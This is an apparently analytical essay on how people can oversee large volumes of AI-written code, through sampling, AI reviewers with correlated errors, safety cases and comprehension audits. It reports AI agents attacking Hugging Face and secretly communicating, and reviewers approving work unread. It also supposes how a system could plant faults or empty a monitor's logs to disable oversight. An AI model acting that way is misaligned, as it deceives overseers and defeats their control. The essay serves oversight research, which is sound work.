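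An experiment would have to be very large to measure how review affects rare faults. Suppose one unreviewed change in 1,000 causes a serious incident, and human review would prevent half of these incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 47,000 changes in each group, or 94,000 in total, which is nearly half the number of pull requests that He and colleagues collected over 28 months.

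The company wouldn't have to wait for incidents, though, because the reviews would produce evidence at once. If people carefully read 1,000 randomly chosen changes that had already passed the automated checks, and found only two faults serious enough to stop a merge, they would have good reason to think that few such faults were getting past the checks. If they found 50, the flat revert rate would have been misleading.

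Reviewers can report only the faults they recognise, so the company should also plant some known faults and count how many each kind of review catches. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Alan Chan and others, called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation tests whether its reviewers and monitors would catch an AI system trying to sabotage the organisation's research. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies look back at the defects they have found and record each one's severity, how long it went undiscovered, and how much human and automated review the code had received. The revert rate doesn't include the time to discovery, which would reveal slow harms.

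## Whether AI reviewers can close the gap

The most common reply to the volume problem is that AI can review AI output, as it came to do for most pull requests at the customer-support company. Automated review could keep pace with output where hiring more reviewers can't, because extra computing power can be used to review code as well as write it.

The main objection to AI reviewers is that their approval justifies confidence only if the assessor has reason to trust them. An assessor who uses them to make up for a shortage of time therefore has to establish that trust, and checking them with another AI system raises the same problem for that system.

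The exchange may still be worth making, because the assessor has to trust only one reviewer, however much output that reviewer reads. If the reviewer finds all 300 faults planted in some code, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar faults. This estimate applies to real use only if the planted faults resemble the real ones and the reviewer works as carefully as it did in the test.

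### What automated review catches

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tested the tool retrospectively on the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. If the tool had reviewed every change, it would have caught "roughly a third" of those bugs before they reached users.

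The reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs. Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs there were or how many false alarms the reviewer raised. If the test covered 30 bugs, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the test mainly measures how well Claude checks people's work. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and it may be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

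More thorough automated review can find more bugs. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, one Anthropic team plotted the share of bugs found against the number and thoroughness of the reviewing agents. The team chose the most intensive version because the extra robustness cost little. This fits the cost view, but such a plot can include only bugs that somebody already knows about.

An AI reviewer may also approve work without reading it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by other AI models and could look up the source of each line. It was told that a lookup would take 3 minutes and that an escaped error would lose 10 hours. Nine lookups covered a whole draft, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer almost always checked either the whole draft or none of it,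 and it switched between the two near that rate. When a lookup exposed a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it in all 20 cases.

So if a company tells its AI reviewer that the code is reliable, the reviewer may approve the code without reading it, as busy people may. But the company can log what an AI reviewer opens. The log would show whether the reviewer opened the code before approving it, which the customer-support company's records did not show for its reviewers.

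False alarms also take up people's time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct code to be faulty. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. People then have to read 1,080 changes, 990 of which are sound, and ten faulty changes go through unread. At an hour each, the flagged changes fit within a budget of 2,000 hours, but if output grew fivefold, they would take 5,400 hours.

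A company could avoid this by letting the reviewer fix whatever it flags, but then the reviewer may break correct code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges reviewers by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts both the faults they fix and those they introduce.

### How much is left for people to read

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much AI output people still have to check. He tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling an account. Each model did each task in three set-ups. The plain tool only did the task. The second also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item, and to decline if the document didn't support an answer. The third did all this and then checked its own output against the source.

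Ahuja assumed that people would review the lowest-confidence items first, and that at most 1% of all items could remain wrong afterwards. He chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share needing human review | Error limit held | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| With sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
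| With self-checking as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

People have to review everything the plain tool produces because they have no way to choose which outputs to check. Including a confidence level with each output roughly halves their work, but the error limit did not hold in three configurations.

Self-checking saved a little more reading but nearly doubled the time taken. Ahuja calls it the only set-up that broke the error limit, but it broke the limit in just one more configuration than the second set-up did. The review figures are better evidence against it. The cut-off selected 44% of its output for review, but with hindsight people would have needed to review 47% on average to stay within the limit. Self-checking also didn't detectably improve accuracy.

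Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the cut-off also requires knowing the right answers, and in one case Ahuja's answer key was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All of his automated checks passed, and he found the error only because a result looked implausible.

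*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a similar approach for research, in which people are sent to the claims on which the checking tools disagree. It acknowledges the same weakness, since a claim that every tool misreads in the same way "will look clean".

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same faults, both will miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

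*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical.

Shared errors cause the same problem when separately written versions of a program vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs, and several versions often failed on the same input. In a passage that Ganssle quotes, they reject independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

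*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The study combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average majority of three. But if three programs had each failed independently at the average program's rate, their majority would have been wrong less than once in the million inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different model or programming language won't necessarily remove that kind of error, because every version starts from the same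 specification.

Those experiments concern writing programs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

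The paper converts this into an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), which is about 1.4 for *n* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.56. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, or about 1.8, so any number of judges this strongly correlated would provide less independent evidence than two uncorrelated judges. The table applies the correlations to reviewers who each miss 10% of faults.

| Correlation between errors | Share that two reviewers both miss | Limit on the effective number |
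| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1% | None |
| 0.21 (ten judges built from five small open models) | 2.9% | 4.8 |
| 0.56 (the three leading models) | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 1 |

The figures are only a rough guide to code review, since finding a fault differs from choosing between two answers. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Still, the figures show why a company can't count on gaining confidence by adding more AI reviewers, and they support the assumption in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a verifying AI shares blind spots with the AI it checks.

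The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another kind of AI judge, though its data can't show why.

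Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between leading and small models was 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more mistakes, and a majority of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

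Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than its difference from Claude. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews lack the original output. Even if the results hold, the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

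### Reading the Hugging Face record

The people who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to rely on AI reviewers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the record. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, and the researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

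Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, those agents could read a record of that size in less than four minutes.

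The transcripts were too long for the researchers to review themselves, and the AI agents' analysis of them was also too long to review fully. It ran to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents made twelve searches of the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and for three of these the researchers didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

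The researchers also found serious errors in the agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever they were reading about. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that an action during the attack was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the action sound too worrying.

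GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and doubted that the researchers would have detected them.

Checks that didn't depend on an agent's judgement worked better. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. This showed that their early set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied many more. With the larger set, the agent could trace 99 of the 100 messages to a transcript. They also had to estimate when actions took place, and OpenAI gave them the exact times of 20 actions so they could test their method. They had no similar test for whether a summary described an agent's motives fairly.

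METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, which suggests that the original problem was largely a volume gap. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The resulting account was useful, but METR has less confidence in it than in its accounts of simpler incidents.

### Weaker, equal and stronger reviewers

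An AI reviewer turns a volume gap into an ability gap if no amount of study would show people how far to trust it, even though they could judge any single item it approved. Otherwise, they still have a volume gap.

A reviewer weaker than the producer is usually easier to test and less able to deceive people, but it may miss more. Stronger systems were harder to oversee in experiments by Engels and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. A weak reviewer can also reject good work. Suppose the producer answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the reviewer, which would answer 800 correctly, passes only the answers that match its own. If the reviewer also fails on all 50 questions that the producer got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 30 of them, it will pass those 30. It will reject the other 20 wrong answers, along with 150 correct ones. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this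 kind underrated models more accurate than themselves.

People can settle those 170 disputes and read a sample of the rest, so the remaining gap is still one of volume, and usually smaller. A weak reviewer can even be enough by itself if the work is easy to check. For example, HOL Light's small core can verify difficult proofs that it could never find.

When the reviewer is as capable as the producer, and especially when it is a copy, the main danger is that it will miss the same faults the producer missed. For common accidental faults, this is still a volume gap, because people can read a random sample of the approved changes and estimate how many faults both systems missed.

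The answer is different for rare faults that a system might plant deliberately. A sample will probably miss them, so the assessor has to rely on the reviewer's honesty, and any doubt about the producer applies equally to a reviewer that is a copy of it. The assessor also can't assume that the two will act separately, since about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other during the July incident. If models can also recognise tests, a reviewer that finds faults planted by the assessor won't necessarily report real ones. More testing may not resolve this. If it doesn't, the volume gap becomes an ability gap for any claim that depends on there being no deliberate fault.

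A stronger reviewer should catch more of the producer's mistakes. But Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A company may also have no stronger reviewer available, for example when its most capable model writes its most important code.

People can test a stronger reviewer like any other if they can still judge its verdicts. The volume gap most clearly becomes an ability gap when they can't. They may start with 10,000 changes, any of which they could have read, and end up depending on one system whose judgement they can't evaluate.

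People can rely less on an AI reviewer's judgment by asking for evidence they can check, such as an input that makes the program fail. But a reviewer that finds no fault has no such input to show. Unless it can supply a proof, people have to judge its approval by how often it has missed faults before.

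## What a safety case can claim about unread work

Suppose a company's AI agents have added 400,000 lines to the code that trains its next model, in 4,000 changes of about 100 lines each. People have read a quarter of the changes. All the code has passed its tests, and an AI reviewer has examined every line. People reading 200 to 400 lines an hour would need 750 to 1,500 hours to read the other 300,000 lines, but the company wants to start training now. An assessor can't honestly call the code "reviewed and safe", but the evidence supports some narrower claims.

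### A claim about 400,000 lines

What the assessor can claim about the unread changes depends on how the company chose which ones to read. If reviewers drew the 1,000 changes at random after the agents had finished, the assessor can also use their findings to draw conclusions about the other 3,000. If they found no serious faults, the assessor can be 95% confident that at most ten of the 4,000 changes contain one, because a random quarter would miss all of eleven faulty changes only about 4% of the time. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious faults they read, the limit rises to 22. If engineers picked the changes that looked most important, the assessor can say more about those changes but very little about the rest.

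It also matters whether people read the changes before or after the tests and the AI review. Suppose they had found ten serious faults, which would suggest about thirty more in the unread changes. If they read code that had already passed both checks, those thirty got past both. If they read first, the later checks may have caught most of the thirty, but the assessor couldn't say how many without knowing how often the checks miss the same faults.

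The table assumes that people read last and found nothing serious, and that the AI reviewer had earlier found 270 of 300 planted faults.

| Evidence | What the assessor can claim | What remains unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People read a random quarter | At most ten changes contain a serious fault that these readers would recognise (95% confidence) | No unread change contains a serious fault |
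| All the code passed its tests | The code gave the expected results in the situations the tests cover | The code will work throughout a six-week training run, if no test lasted more than an hour |
| An AI reviewer examined every line | The reviewer finds roughly 86% to 93% of faults like the planted ones | The reviewer would find unfamiliar faults, or report one that a copy of itself had placed deliberately |

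This evidence does not show that a particular safeguard works. Suppose the safety case depends on a monitor that records everything the model does during training. The evidence does not rule out ten faulty changes, and one could be enough to disable the monitor.

Reading the lines that control the monitor would deal with this faster than more random reading. If there are 6,000 such lines among the new ones, people have probably read about 1,500 of them and could read the other 4,500 in 11 to 23 hours. They could also test the running monitor by having a program take 3,000 known actions. If the monitor recorded them all, it probably misses fewer than about one in 1,000 actions of that kind.

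The assessor could then write:

1. This claim covers one version of the training code, for one training run, on computers with no internet access.
2. People have read all 6,000 new lines that control the monitor and found no fault that would stop it recording.
3. The monitor recorded all 3,000 actions in a trial.
4. People have read a random quarter of the changes after the automated checks. At most ten of the 4,000 changes are likely to contain a serious fault that these readers would recognise.
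5. Nobody has read the remaining 295,500 lines, and one of them could disable the monitor by accident or by design. The case therefore relies on a separate program, which the training code can't alter, to stop the run if records stop arriving.

A company might prefer to leave out item 5, but without it a critic wouldn't know what to challenge. The assessor would also need evidence that the separate program works. Item 1 matters because the agents will probably keep changing the code, and each new version needs either its own evidence or a reason to think the earlier evidence still applies.

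If the new code used a training method that no engineer could understand, items 2 and 4 would lose most of their value, but the trial and the separate program could still support the safety case.

### Examining the people who accepted the work

Reading 1,000 separate changes doesn't show whether anyone understands how all 4,000 fit together. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would test this by questioning the people responsible. Each audit covers a "contribution", a unit of research work defined by its purpose and not its size, such as a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

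An audit would go as follows:

1. Outside auditors with specialist knowledge learn how the company's systems work, then follow its research as it happens. They select contributions partly at random and partly because of warning signs, such as a team producing more code while reviewers comment less.
2. The auditors study the chosen contribution without telling the people responsible. They may use AI to help, but must learn enough to ask the questions themselves.
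3. The auditors call the contributors to an oral examination at short notice, lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, the group needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect, and the auditors look for evidence that this understanding existed when the company approved the work.
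5. After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution, and stop releasing or internally using anything that depends on it, until the auditors confirm that people understand it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the halt remains in force meanwhile.

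The paper includes an invented example, drafted by an AI model, of a fault that ordinary review might miss. A team has built a program that tries many ways of adjusting a model and automatically sends the best-scoring version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, but somebody has reviewed every pull request and all the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores any attempt that ends early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program instead replaces missing scores with the median of the completed attempts. An unfinished attempt could therefore get the best score without having taken every test. Nobody knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit.

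In another invented example, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the benchmark on a different machine and keeps the second, more normal result. The engineer admits that the rerun doesn't justify discarding the first result. The team still passes, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether their scientific judgement is good. A pass is therefore evidence that somebody could explain the work and probably diagnose a fault in it, but it doesn't show that the work has no faults.

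Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The number of audits needed doesn't rise with the amount of code, which is a great advantage over reading it all. But if all 17 audits passed, the assessor could only be 95% confident that fewer than about 16% of contributions would fail, and a single contribution that nobody understands might be enough to disable a monitor.

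The audits would also take a lot of time. For a trial of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, in addition to the auditors' initial training. At that rate, 17 audits would take auditors about 770 hours, roughly as long as a fast reader would need for the 300,000 unread lines. Reading would be better for finding faults in individual lines, but the audits would be a better test of whether anybody understands the whole.

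### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues report no trial at any laboratory, and they describe their grading standards as immature. They suggest a three-month pilot in which a failure would not force the company to stop work. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. But if the pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the auditors had missed gaps in their understanding. One test would be to examine people who had no part in a contribution and had studied it for only a day. If they passed, the examination would be too easy.

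Bodkin and colleagues say that contributors would not have to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour. If they did, everyone would fail, because nobody fully understands modern AI systems. This exemption makes the audits feasible, but it also leaves out one of the most important ability gaps. A team could pass because it understood every part of its training code, yet have little idea what the resulting model had learned.

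Contributors might also cram for the examination, though the short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder. Someone who crams successfully ends up understanding the work, which is useful, but the audit would then provide little evidence about the contributions that nobody had crammed for. That would undermine the calculation about 17 audits, which assumes that the audited contributions are typical.

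Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits by outside firms that the company doesn't choose. To keep companies from blaming employees for systems they can't control, their proposal would have auditors grade the group and bar managers from using the results in performance reviews. This would help, although coworkers may still resent someone whose answers delay a release.

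Finally, a company may argue that AI can review the code well enough that people don't need to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until somebody makes a strong safety case for doing without it. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as is usual for safety cases. Companies that compete on speed may not accept that voluntarily, so Bodkin and colleagues eventually want regulators to require the audits.

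### Producing less

A company could instead limit its agents to writing only as much code as people can read. In the example, people read 100,000 lines in the time the agents took to write 400,000. With that limit, the same work would take four times as long, unless the company hired more reviewers or got the agents to do it with less code.

Setting the limit is hard because a line of code can take seconds or hours to check. Naito faces the same problem with patents, where an application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work to review than one with fifty claims and 120 pages. He proposes scoring each submission on features that a computer can count, and making submissions above the limit wait. He avoids judging their content because an AI judge could be wrong and a human judge would use up the time he is trying to save. In his simulations, this postpones the overload by a median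 of three years compared with only improving review. The advantage usually disappears if the scheme's effect fades within about six years, for example because people learn to get around it. The ranges used in these simulations were assumed rather than measured.

For code, a company might count lines, files and the number of other modules that depend on a change. Agents could then score well by writing code that is short but hard to read. The limit also doesn't ensure that people read carefully or recognise what they see, only that they have time to read.

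The main drawback of limiting output to what people can review is slower work. OpenAI recently paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company describes this as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company that limited its output this way would face the same problem, though OpenAI paused for a different reason.

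### Reading what could do most harm

Reading only the most dangerous code takes much less time. The 6,000 lines that control the monitor are 1.5% of the total, and two people could each read all of them in a combined 30 to 60 hours. But this works only if the company knows in advance which code is dangerous. A routine change elsewhere might empty the folder where the monitor keeps its records, and a system trying to disable the monitor would have good reason to do it from code that nobody thought worth reading.

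OpenAI used a similar ranking to decide what to monitor. It focused on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its leading models and its most advanced reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. In 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it extended monitoring to more activity in which models use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the monitored activity. Most of this monitoring is automatic, so it isn't a direct test of human code review, but ranking code also requires people to predict where trouble will start.

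In the new monitoring, automated classifiers pass suspicious activity to AI investigators, which alert staff to likely violations. When an alert involves a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This leaves staff with much less to review, but they may never see what the classifiers miss.

A random sample of the supposedly harmless code can show whether the ranking is any good. If people find serious faults in the sample, the company has misjudged what is dangerous and should read more of the code. The sample won't reliably catch a single planted fault, so the company would still need containment.

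### Safety cases that nobody reads

Listing all this evidence could make the safety case too long to read. Anthropic expects that a full safety case for an advanced AI system "could easily be hundreds of pages long", but also wants the argument to be clear and checkable. That length may be manageable, since an assessor who spends five minutes on each page could read 400 pages in about 33 hours. Reading the logs, test results and code behind those pages would take far longer.

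Britain's Nimrod Review (2009) shows what can happen when people approve a safety case without reading it properly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified this danger but did not, and which left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

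Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. He also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail. He recommended making them short and easy to understand, and calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming that the system is safe.

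An assessor can sample the evidence but should read the entire argument, because one bad step may defeat it. Keeping the argument to perhaps twenty pages would therefore help, with the evidence stored elsewhere and each claim clearly linked to the records that support it. The assessor could then follow every link for the most important claims and a random sample of the rest. An AI summary of a long argument would be a poor substitute unless the assessor could tell what it left out.

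### What laboratories say they require

OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

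*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a process in which staff would check training datasets both by hand and with AI agents. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the argument was valid.

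The dissenting report is a good answer to long safety cases if its writer has time to examine the evidence. But the paper mentions no requirement for people to read AI-written training code or show that they understand it. Each leader could approve a run based on a well-written argument about code that nobody had read.

By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection in case one fails, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. This approach is close to the fourth view, because isolation and monitoring can limit the harm from code that nobody has read.

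The measures that laboratories publish track how much work AI does more than how well people understand that work. Bodkin and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic report how often people intervene in agents' work. But an engineer may intervene only because a program crashed, without having read the code. Neither company has said what level of any such measure would make it slow down. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was at a stage of AI adoption that Bodkin and colleagues describe as one where reviews are automatic and people manage by exception. Bodkin and colleagues found no requirement at that stage for documentation that people can understand.

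Outside assessors could now look into this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that will give four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to source code and discussions with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.

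The terms would make a comprehension audit harder to publish, because such an audit depends almost entirely on employees' answers. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer couldn't explain a critical piece of training code, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.
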